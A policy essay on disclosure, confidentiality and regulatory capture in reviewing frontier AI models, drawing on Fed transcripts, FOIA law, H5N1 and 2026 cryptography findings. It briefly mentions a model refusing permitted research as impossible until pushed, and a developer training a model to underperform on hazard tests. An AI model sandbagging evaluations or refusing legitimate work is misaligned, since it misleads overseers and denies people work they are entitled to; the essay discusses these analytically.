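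Some of the best evidence on how officials respond to openness comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from a congressman, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Chairman Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

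Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said in the four years before and after the change. Each meeting had a round of mostly prepared remarks on the economy, followed by a discussion of interest rates in which members responded to Greenspan's proposal. After the change, members used 53 percent more numbers in their remarks on the economy. In the interest-rate discussion, they spoke at greater length but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions.

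Those averages could reflect changes in the economy. The Fed had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed, because newcomers have more need to establish a reputation. In the prepared round, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48 percent relative to the veterans', and they raised a wider range of topics. In the interest-rate discussion, their questions fell by 52 percent relative to the veterans', and they kept to a narrower range of topics.

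Newcomers also became more likely to go along with Greenspan, but this is the weakest finding. The effect was only 3.5 percent, and it lost statistical significance when the transcripts were sorted into 70 topics instead of 40.

To weigh the extra preparation against the conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised turned up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. They don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved. The measure can overstate influence, since a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan was about to discuss would also score well.

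None of these officials was deciding whether to approve a product from a company that might later hire them, so the study doesn't show whether openness stops officials from hiding evidence. It does suggest that officials care about what people will read five years later. It also suggests publishing what officials prepare in advance, such as written reviews of an application, and being more cautious about publishing their internal debates. The Bank of England does roughly this. After eight years, it publishes transcripts of the day on which its rate-setters read out prepared statements, but not of the previous day's free discussion. The case for privacy is much weaker for officials' conversations with applicants.

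### Judging officials by their decisions

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) explains why openness might make experts conform. It distinguishes between seeing what an expert decided and seeing how the decision turned out.

His abstract numerical example applies easily to product reviews. In this version, half of all products are dangerous and half of all reviewers are good. A good reviewer always recognises a dangerous product but can only guess about a safe one, and a bad reviewer always guesses. Seeing danger is therefore a sign of talent. A reviewer who sees it has a 3 in 5 chance of being good, and one who doesn't has a 1 in 3 chance.

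If employers can see the recommendations as well as the results, a reviewer who sees no danger will want to issue a warning anyway. Employers know this, so they learn nothing from the recommendations. Reviewers end up giving the same recommendation whatever they have seen, and they are right half the time. If employers see only whether each reviewer was right, reviewers do best by reporting honestly, and they are right five times in eight.

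The result holds only when one finding reflects much better on the reviewer than the other. When the difference is small, publishing recommendations does no harm and helps employers identify the good reviewers. Prat also finds that disclosing decisions is safer when people are more likely to see the consequences. He gives the example of Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

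The consequences of releasing an AI model may stay unclear for years, so Prat's theory gives more reason to worry about publishing each reviewer's vote on a model than on a drug. But the reviewers in his theory can only vote yes or no. A reviewer who had to support a warning with test results would find it harder to bluff.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that revealing the consequences of decisions can also do harm if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. Approving it will probably turn out to be right, so a reviewer who wants a good track record will approve it, even though a 10 percent risk is far too high. An agency can reduce this problem by judging reviewers on the quality of their analysis rather than on how often they are right.

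### Open meetings and private conversations

The Government in the Sunshine Act (1976) generally requires US agencies run by a board or commission to deliberate in public. It applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but not to the FDA, which has a single head. The full board or commission may not meet privately to settle a matter in advance, but its members may still talk in pairs.

The Fed's interest-rate committee holds closed meetings and isn't bound by the Act, though it otherwise stays close to the Act's rules. Even with the meetings closed, much of the persuasion happened outside them. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

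Calomiris (2020) argues that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting so that they don't appear in the vote. The Fed's governors, who all work in Washington, cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the next 20 years. The presidents of the regional Fed banks, who work in 12 different cities, cast 72 in those 20 years. The timing fits the discovery that transcripts of the meetings existed, but the votes had long been public, and Greenspan may have become more dominant.

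Private talks between Greenspan and the governors probably don't explain the changes in how members spoke, because the effects Hansen and colleagues found got stronger when they excluded the other governors.

This evidence on open-meeting law is limited and doesn't bear directly on capture. But it supports logging every contact with an applicant, as proposed earlier, because officials can avoid a duty that applies only to formal meetings by not holding any.

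### Information capture

Fear of exposure also fails to deter capture when the damaging fact is on file but nobody can find it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term "information capture" for the excessive use of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A firm with enough lawyers and engineers can send letters, memos, comments and petitions throughout a proceeding. The agency has to consider all of them, however long, and the firm's opponents have to read them if they want to reply. The firm may be able to exhaust its opponents without convincing them, and once they drop out, the agency has no one to tell it which material is padding.

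Wagner blames information capture on what she calls "filter failure". Administrative law doesn't make participants sort and condense what they submit, and often rewards them for doing the opposite. Firms pack the record for later lawsuits, and an agency that fears being sued has its own reasons to do the same. Information capture can therefore happen even when officials are determined to resist it or the firm isn't trying to overwhelm anyone.

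The effect on deterrence can be large. Suppose, again for illustration, that a critic has time to read 500 pages and that one page reports a failed test. In a 500-page file, the critic will find it. In a 10,000-page file with no useful index, a random 500 pages would have a 1 in 20 chance of including it. If there is a 0.9 chance that the test is on file and a 0.5 chance that someone acts on it, p falls from 0.45 to about 0.02, even though the agency has withheld nothing.

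Language models can now read 10,000 pages in minutes, so this part of Wagner's argument is weaker than it was in 2010. They help less when the padding is plausible analysis that no one can check without the firm's data.

The study of 90 air-pollution rules fits her account, but it didn't test whether the length of the files kept public interest groups from taking part in most of them. The groups may have been too short of staff to take part even if the files had been shorter.

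Several of Wagner's remedies would reduce the advantage of submitting more material. Judges would defer more readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups had participated actively, and appointed advocates could stand in for missing groups. Participants would have to filter their own submissions. She would also give agency experts an early period to develop policy without lobbying or lawsuits. In an approval, a simple filter would be an index signed by the applicant, listing every test and its result, with a penalty for leaving any out. The supporting file could then be as long as the agency needed.

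### When lobbyists gain more than the public

A trade association that pays people to watch an agency every day can use almost anything the agency publishes. A company can learn from a contact log what its rivals have asked for and which officials agreed to see them, and so whom to call next. Most people who would be harmed by a bad approval will never open the log, so they benefit only if a journalist, a campaign group or a legislator reads it for them.

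Disclosure can also help a firm check whether an official did the favor it paid for. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm knows what the agency has found. Without that knowledge, it could not tell an official who had hidden a finding from one who had nothing to hide. Publishing each reviewer's vote would similarly show an applicant whom to reward with a job. Secret ballots solve much the same problem in elections. An agency could keep signed reviews on file and publish the arguments without the names. Outsiders could not then check whether a lenient reviewer later joined the applicant, so an inspector general would have to.

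Firms also complain about decisions that hurt them but not about those that help them. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which officials who worry about their reputations lean towards generous decisions, even though no firm has offered them anything. This bias grows the more they care about reputation. Disclosure could make it worse if only the applicant understands the record well enough to complain about it.

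Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* argues that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than people assume, and his essay version for the Niskanen Center adds that the rules can make capture worse. For example, a drug company invoked the FDA's duty to explain itself to halt the release of refusal letters.

Bringing more groups into a proceeding doesn't always help. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists want the firm to produce less because it pollutes, and the firm wants to hide its low costs. Both gain if Congress doesn't learn those costs, so stronger environmental groups raise the firm's profits. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress can't shut the firm down, so such an alliance is less likely in an approval, where the agency can refuse the product. Laffont and Tirole also accept that better-organised consumers may help if they act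 as watchdogs and bring their own information.

### Which kinds of influence a record can expose

The deterrence model assumes that officials know they have something to hide. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory of capture, in which well-organised interests beat scattered ones, with "cultural" capture, in which an industry gradually gets regulators to think the way it does. An official who sincerely shares a developer's view of which risks matter could publish the whole file with a clear conscience, because they aren't weighing a benefit against the chance of exposure.

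Much of the influence on AI policy may be of this kind. The table lists the channels that experts in Wei and colleagues' study named most often, with the reported count for each. The last two columns show how each channel would apply to an approval.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What an approval record can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The tests the agency ran and its reasons for the limits | Risks that nobody proposed to test |
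| Advocacy | 13 | Who met officials and what they asked for | Conversations that nobody logged |
| Academic capture | 10 | Which experts the agency consulted, and any funding they declared | Research that never took place |
| Information management | 9 | Gaps between the firm's evidence and the agency's own results | Tests that the firm never reported |
| Status | 7 | Who attended a meeting | Why officials found a famous person more convincing |
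| Media capture | 7 | Almost nothing | How press coverage shaped officials' views |

The counts show in how many interviews people described a channel as important, not how well the channel works. The interviewer showed people a list of channels before asking about them, which may have reminded them of some. The interviews also concerned AI policy in general. In the review of a single model, selective evidence could matter more than these figures suggest, because the developer knows its own system best.

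Disclosure is most useful against private advocacy. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. If officials published what companies asked them for, anyone could compare the two positions. Selective evidence is harder to catch because outsiders need a fuller record to compare it with, such as the FDA's files on antidepressants.

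Disclosure reveals only part of academic capture. A declaration of interests can show that a developer paid for an adviser's laboratory, but not that a promising line of research ended because no company wanted to fund it. If officials then choose their tests from the published research, the record will be accurate but will not show what that research is missing.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts industry influence into 27 patterns and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The articles date from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common type of influence was "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Another large group was "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust,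 privacy, copyright and labour law.

Articles can quote a slogan more easily than they can report a private meeting, so this method probably overstates the share of influence that is public. Under the earlier definition, a slogan also counts as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public. Still, the emphasis on framing matches what the experts told Wei and colleagues a couple of years before. An agency can't expose a narrative that companies already repeat in speeches and advertisements, so critics have to answer it with a better argument.

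Birhane and colleagues also describe donations, jobs for former policymakers, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. Public registers can expose these fairly well. But this information belongs in officials' financial declarations rather than in the file on a particular model, so a reader would have to connect the two.

Wei and colleagues' remedies follow a similar division. They recommend transparency against advocacy and donations, and independent funding against academic capture. They offer no specific remedy for shared identity, social networks and status, and call for more research. More broadly, they advise building technical expertise in government and civil society. An agency whose scientists had worked on a neglected risk would be more likely to notice that the developer's list of tests omitted it.

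## What must stay confidential when a frontier model is reviewed

In the deterrence example above, a redaction that halved readers' chance of understanding a record made it safe for an official to hide a failed test. Some redactions in a frontier model's review file are unavoidable, but most of these can leave visible the facts readers would use to judge the decision.

### Six classes of information

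| Class | Harm from publication | What an outsider could check with it | Least revealing form that still permits the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone could run the model and remove its safeguards | Every claim about how the model behaves | A digital fingerprint of the approved version, and supervised access for testers |
| How the developer secures the weights | Thieves would learn which defences to attack | Whether someone is likely to steal the model | The security standard, the inspector's name, the date and the result |
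| Training methods and other trade secrets | Rivals could copy expensive research | Whether the developer trained the model on the test material | The developer's signed answer to that question, which the agency checks against training records |
| Hazardous capability findings | Attackers could learn what the model would help them do | Whether the result justifies the decision | The score beside the limit, with the uncertainty |
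| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers could use them before anyone fixes them | How capable the model is, and how quickly the developer reported what it found | The number, severity and reporting delay, with details after the fix |
| Customer and partner names | Lost business and broken contracts | Whether evaluators or officials have a conflict of interest | Evaluators' names and funding, and customers by sector |

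The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one of them. An inspector can use it to confirm that the model on sale is the one the agency tested. Members of the public can't repeat the calculation without the weights, so they still depend on the inspector.

Most training methods have little bearing on whether a model is safe to release, but training on test material can hide a hazard. A developer could train a model to do badly on the particular tasks in a hazard test without removing the underlying ability. Readers need to know whether that happened, and they can learn it without seeing the developer's other training methods.

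Some of the information in the file may belong to other companies. Andrea Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that developers license data from third parties and work with outside evaluators, usually under non-disclosure agreements. She recommends rewriting those contracts to allow safety disclosures. An evaluator's name should be public because readers need it to judge whether the evaluator is independent. Customers' names matter less, except when a customer is another part of the government that wants the model approved. That interest should be disclosed in the file, even if the department isn't named.

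Secrecy about a vulnerability should have an end date. Once users have a fix, publishing the details does little harm and lets outsiders see whether the developer handled the problem well.

### Why weights are easier than findings

Leaked weights could do more damage than anything else in the file, but they are the easiest item to withhold because the agency can give its reasons without them. It approves or refuses a model based on what the model does in tests. Even experts can infer only a little about a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. Outsiders who doubt a result need to run the model again, which they can do on the developer's computers. The developer could secretly give them a different version, but an inspector could detect that with the fingerprint. The agency may not need its own copy of the weights either, in which case they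 couldn't leak from its file.

Hazardous capability findings are harder to handle because a finding that justifies refusing approval may also help an attacker. But if the agency says only that the risks were too high, outsiders cannot tell whether it had sound reasons or was favouring a rival.

The danger of disclosure also depends on what the agency decides. Once a model is on sale, an attacker can use a description of how testers got round its safeguards. If the agency refuses the model, outsiders can't use it, so the same description is less useful, although it might encourage theft or work on similar models. An agency can therefore often disclose more about the weaknesses of a model it refused than about those of one it approved. This is awkward because a captured agency is most likely to be wrong when it approves a model.

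### A biological-risk evaluation, line by line

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model in the earlier statement of reasons, applies to release a successor, Model B. The figures below are also invented.

| Line of the record | Published | Kept in the confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons? | The specific agents and techniques of concern |
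| Evaluator | The outside laboratory's name and any funding from the developer | Names of individual staff |
| Threshold | A lead of 10 points over novices using only a search engine, fixed before the test | Nothing |
| Participants | 60 novices with the model and 60 without it | Their identities |
| Tasks and protocols | The tasks were harmless substitutes, and two independent experts reviewed them | The tasks, the laboratory protocols and the marking scheme |
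| Prompts | Participants had four hours of training in using the model | The prompts and the model's answers |
| Result | 34 percent of steps completed with the model and 17 percent without, with a standard deviation of 25 points in each group | Results for each step |
| Safeguard | A filter on biology questions, which expert testers got round in 6 hours against a minimum of 20 | How they did it |
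| Verdict | Fail | Nothing |
| Dissent | One of eight reviewers would have allowed release to vetted laboratories, because the true lead may be below the limit | Any argument that depends on a particular task |

Readers can check the dissenter's argument against the published column and decide whether they agree, without knowing any of the tasks. The model gave novices a lead of 17 points. With 60 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of that lead is 25 × √(1/60 + 1/60), or about 4.6 points. The 95 percent range is roughly two standard errors either side, so the true lead probably lies between 8 and 26 points. The limit of 10 falls inside that range, so the dissenter has a point. The agency could answer that the best estimate is well above the limit and that the safeguard failed too.

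Readers without access to the annex can't judge whether the tasks were a fair substitute for the dangerous work. If the tasks were much easier, a high score would mean little. Someone with access has to make that judgement, and the public record should identify who made it.

Publishing the results for each step would show an attacker where the model is most useful, even though the results look like harmless statistics. Another reason to withhold the tasks and prompts is that a developer could use them to train its next model to defeat the test.

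The agency should publish the same types of information for every model. If it published scores only for models that passed, a missing score would reveal a failure. Officials could also leave out a score to hide that a model had barely passed.

### The dispute over H5N1

Biologists had a similar argument about H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

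The compromise lasted about three months. Flu researchers wanted the details so that they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. Nobody had a working system for giving the withheld parts to the scientists who needed them. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many people had feared. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final paper to the journal. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

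No known attack has used either paper, but biological attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that publication was safe. The dispute is better evidence about when to decide who can read confidential material. The board proposed a confidential version before anyone had settled who could read it, and the plan collapsed. An AI agency should choose the readers of its annex before the first dangerous finding arrives. It would have a stronger case for secrecy than the board had in one respect, because laboratories around the world had a use for the flu data, while few people have a legitimate need for prompts that draw dangerous answers from a model.

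### HAWK, where anyone could run the attack

In 2026 AI developers twice had to decide what to publish about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. Such a discovery is also evidence about the model, because an attacker using the same model might find the same weakness.

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. It was one of nine candidates in the later stages of a US competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and nobody was using it to protect real systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

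HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find unusually short steps between points, which gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions increases. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice to reduce the problem to lattices of n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, that is 257 dimensions.

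Anthropic published the full method and code for attacking HAWK-256, a smaller version of the HAWK signature scheme that its designers provided as a target. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone with such a server could generate a fresh key, run the attack and check whether the recovered key produced a valid signature. The code rejects the larger versions, which remain impractical to attack.

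Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. They had the most reason to look for a mistake in it, but on July 29, the day after publication, they confirmed that it worked and withdrew HAWK from the competition.

Keeping the cryptographic weakness secret would have achieved little. Two researchers had already shown that a suitable symmetry would make an attack possible, and a human reached similar results later that week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

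The public could check the attack on HAWK but not how the model had found it. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview, so outsiders had to take the company's word that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with help from someone who was not an expert in lattices. A regulator reviewing the model would have cared more about those facts than about HAWK itself.

Published results can still be hard to check. Alongside its attack on HAWK, Anthropic released a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The AES attack needs too much data for anyone to run it from start to finish, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the method. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify but questioned how real the improvement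 on AES was.

### The unnamed weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies did not name any algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which does not describe any findings.

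Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were mathematical and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates, and set no date for publishing the rest.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closest to providing an outside check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but he would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, he referred journalists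 to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency.

The confirmation has some value, because the British agency has the expertise to judge such work and little stake in the companies' reputations. But the public could verify only that officials and companies agreed, whereas with HAWK a sceptic could run the code.

Part of the secret may also have leaked. The NSA had published a list of encryption methods for operators of sensitive networks to remove. From that list, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Soghoian (2026) collected this and other unconfirmed guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed and expensive replacement of their systems. If Valsorda guessed right, the leak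 gave attackers a useful hint without giving defenders confirmation.

The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, since they don't expect to finish replacing even their own systems before the first half of 2027. The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker, because the name would help defenders decide what to replace first. But Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, and the name would reveal much of that direction. Even knowing that a weakness exists could help an attacker. Mythos Preview at first refused to work on AES on the grounds that progress was impossible, and a researcher had to push it to continue.

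Withholding all information about timing is harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check this without knowing when the companies found them. They could have published the number of days between discovery and report, which probably would not have helped an attacker.

The public also heard only one side of a policy argument. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A contact log could have recorded the request and the companies' answers without describing any mathematics.

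### When companies claim too much

Companies also want to keep information from competitors and critics. FOIA lets a US agency withhold commercial information that is "confidential", but the statute doesn't define the word. In 1974 a court set a test that protected information if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, and other courts gradually adopted it.

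The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments each year. A trial court ordered the department to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association took over the case and won. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court that the Freedom of Information Act does not require substantial competitive harm for information to count as confidential. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. Three justices would have required some showing of harm.

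A company's own disclosure habits therefore partly determine what the public may see. A developer that has never published its safety results has a stronger claim to secrecy than one that publishes them with every model, even if the results are equally harmless. A 2016 amendment to FOIA may limit this effect, because under it agencies may generally withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing it.

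Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model. Boeing later admitted deceiving the agency about flight-control software that contributed to the crashes. After changes to the plane, the FAA approved its return to service in November 2020 and published a summary of its review. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, had asked for the documents behind the decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them.

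A federal appeals court upheld the FAA's decision to withhold the documents. The head of the FAA had promised Congress transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel (2023), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, wrote that these general promises did not commit the agency to releasing the documents at issue. The court also let the FAA withhold some of its own comments, because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. A Boeing paralegal had argued that even tables of contents could give rivals a "roadmap" to the company's methods. The FAA did reject some of Boeing's objections and released the material they covered.

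Boeing had recently deceived the FAA, so outsiders had an unusually good reason to check the agency's second decision. Six aviation safety experts supported the request for the documents. The public could read the FAA's conclusions but not most of the technical evidence behind them. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the plane was unsafe or that Boeing had captured the FAA.

An AI developer could make Boeing's argument about any agency report that discusses the developer's methods. The agency would probably be in a stronger position to publish results from tests it had designed and run itself, because it would not have obtained them from the developer. In the same case, the FAA accepted that a company can't expect secrecy if the government has explicitly told it the information will become public. An AI agency could therefore print the published column of the evaluation table in its application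 form, so that developers would know the terms before they applied.

### Candour and competition

Companies reply that disclosure makes them less candid. Gorsuch gave this concern some weight, noting that assurances about proprietary information may encourage companies to cooperate with the government and give it information it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI might have hesitated to report their cryptographic findings if they had expected officials to publish them. A developer that fears publicity might also stop looking for dangerous abilities it isn't required to test for.

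This argument is strong for information that companies volunteer and much weaker for information they must provide to win approval. A federal appeals court drew that distinction in 1992 and gave volunteered information more protection. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court saw no persuasive reason to give the word "confidential" two meanings. Congress could restore the distinction for AI models by making the results of required tests public by default, while letting a developer that reports an unexpected danger keep more details private.

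The companies also worry that disclosure helps their rivals. Boeing said its files would give competitors its design details, certification methods and testing processes. Martinez cites a similar argument from technology companies, which regard their safety protocols and ways of reducing risk as competitive advantages. Training methods deserve protection, since copying them could help a less careful developer catch up. The case for keeping safeguards secret is weaker, because the public gains when rivals copy a good one. Copying may give the developer that invented it less reason to invest in the next, but delaying publication by a few months would preserve some of the reward.

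For each item a developer wants withheld, it should have to say whether it is worried about attackers or competitors. The agency should make its own judgment of the danger from attackers, even when the developer is willing to publish. Concern about competitors should not keep an item confidential when readers need it to check a decision about safety. A failed test is not a trade secret just because it would embarrass the developer or help a rival's sales staff.

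## Ways to open part of a record

Dividing a file into published and confidential columns, as in the Model B example, only works if somebody independent reads the confidential column. Otherwise officials can use it to hide whatever embarrasses them. Courts and agencies have several ways to arrange such a review, most of them older than AI. They differ mainly in who reads the confidential material and whether that happens early enough to affect the decision.

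### The redacted decision and its annex

In the simplest arrangement, the agency publishes its statement of reasons and puts everything else in a confidential annex that judges, an inspector general or certain legislators may read. The public can then check whether the published reasons support the decision, and those with access to the annex can check whether it supports the reasons.

When an agency removes a passage from a record, much depends on what it puts in its place. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act (1980), a criminal court may let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant keeps "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. An agency could apply a similar test by asking whether its public text leaves a critic with substantially the same ability to contest an approval. That test would allow a replacement such as "Novices using the model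 completed 17 points more of the work" but not "the model raised some concerns in biology".

A confidential annex does not work as a check if nobody reads it. A legislator with the right to read one has no duty to do so, and may lack the training to understand it. Officials can also leave a document out of both the public record and the annex, and then there is no redaction to make anyone suspicious.

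### The Vaughn index

When someone sues an agency under FOIA, the agency usually has to list what it is withholding in a Vaughn index, named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who wanted the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required the government to link each withheld passage to a specific exemption and justify withholding it. According to LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003), the only alternative is for the judge to read the documents privately, and the requester then can't challenge the redactions because they don't know the agency's reasons.

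An entry for Model B might read "Document 14, laboratory protocol, 22 pages, written by the outside laboratory, April 3; withheld in full because the steps would help an attacker choose a technique". From this, a critic can learn that the protocol exists, who wrote it and when, and can argue that the 22 pages are unlikely to all be dangerous.

Agencies often write index entries too vague to challenge. In *Founding Church of Scientology of Washington, D. C., Inc. v. Bell* (1979), the FBI's index had not matched its deletions to exemptions, and a trial court ordered a new one. The FBI then released about 60 more documents and, for the first time, described each document still in dispute. Having to justify withholding each document may have persuaded the FBI that some weren't worth defending. In a later case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia criticized seven affidavits that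 the Justice Department had filed instead of an index, because most did not describe the withheld material in enough detail for the court to evaluate the department's claims.

The index is also slow to obtain. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* notes that a requester has no right to one while the agency is still processing the request, so in practice they have to sue first. A 2026 lawsuit over the US framework for reviewing frontier models has produced an index, but a model may be out of date by the time a lawsuit gets that result. An AI agency could avoid the wait by publishing an index with every decision, though readers would still have to trust that the agency had listed everything.

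### Protective orders in trade cases

US trade law goes further and lets a company's opponents read its confidential information. In an antidumping case, American manufacturers accuse a foreign rival of selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. The Commerce Department calculates any import duty from the rival's records of costs, customers and sales. The International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have harmed the American industry.

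The manufacturers' outside lawyers can apply for an administrative protective order, which lets them and their economists read the rival's records but not share those records with their clients. Commerce normally has to disclose its calculations within five days of announcing a result, and the lawyers then have five days to rerun the numbers and report any arithmetic errors. Everyone else gets a public version, in which companies may replace a confidential figure with one within 10 percent of it.

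If a lawyer breaks an order, the Commission can ban the lawyer, along with the lawyer's partners and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years. It publishes summaries of breaches, many of which are clerical errors, such as leaving a confidential figure in a public filing.

A protective order would suit a model approval because it lets someone paid to find fault with the evidence see it before the decision is final. But the lawyers who read the evidence can't ask their clients about it, although the clients know the industry best. The method also works only if there is an opponent, which an approval may not have unless the government appoints one.

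Rival AI developers would be willing to oppose an application, but it would be dangerous to let their experts read the whole record. A researcher who has read about a better training method can't forget it, even while honestly trying to obey a confidentiality order. Courts often keep a company's in-house lawyers away from a competitor's secrets if those lawyers help to make the company's business decisions. An AI agency would do better to give rivals' experts only the test results and to show training methods only to readers who don't build models.

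### Cleared participants in nuclear hearings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets some members of the public read sensitive material so that they can contest a licence. The strictest rules apply to "safeguards information", such as the details of a plant's guards and alarms. To read it, a person must pass a background check, including fingerprinting, and show a need to know. For less sensitive material, a signed promise of secrecy may be enough.

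Under the Commission's standard procedure, someone who needs secret material to prepare their objections has only ten days from the hearing notice to ask for it. The staff then have ten days to decide whether the person is likely to have standing and needs the material. If the staff refuse, the person can appeal to a hearing officer. Participants who get access can test the safety analysis with their own experts in a closed session.

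Applicants for access have to explain why they need documents they haven't seen, and staff of the agency whose work they want to criticise are the first to judge the explanation. The right is also limited. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, wanted a closed hearing on the Commission's analysis of a possible terrorist attack on spent fuel stored at the Diablo Canyon plant. The Commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

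Participants also give up some of their freedom to campaign. If they learn something alarming in a closed session, they can tell the hearing officer but not the newspapers.

### Advocates in the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents and terrorists. The targets can't know about the requests, so for decades the judges heard only from the government. An agency that reviews a model with only the developer present likewise hears from one side.

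A 2015 act of Congress requires the court to appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance to advise it when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. The act also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

In October 2018, after hearing from outside lawyers, the court found that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. The government lost its appeal in July 2019 and changed the procedures. It published redacted versions of the rulings in October 2019, so the public could read the reasons about a year after the first decision.

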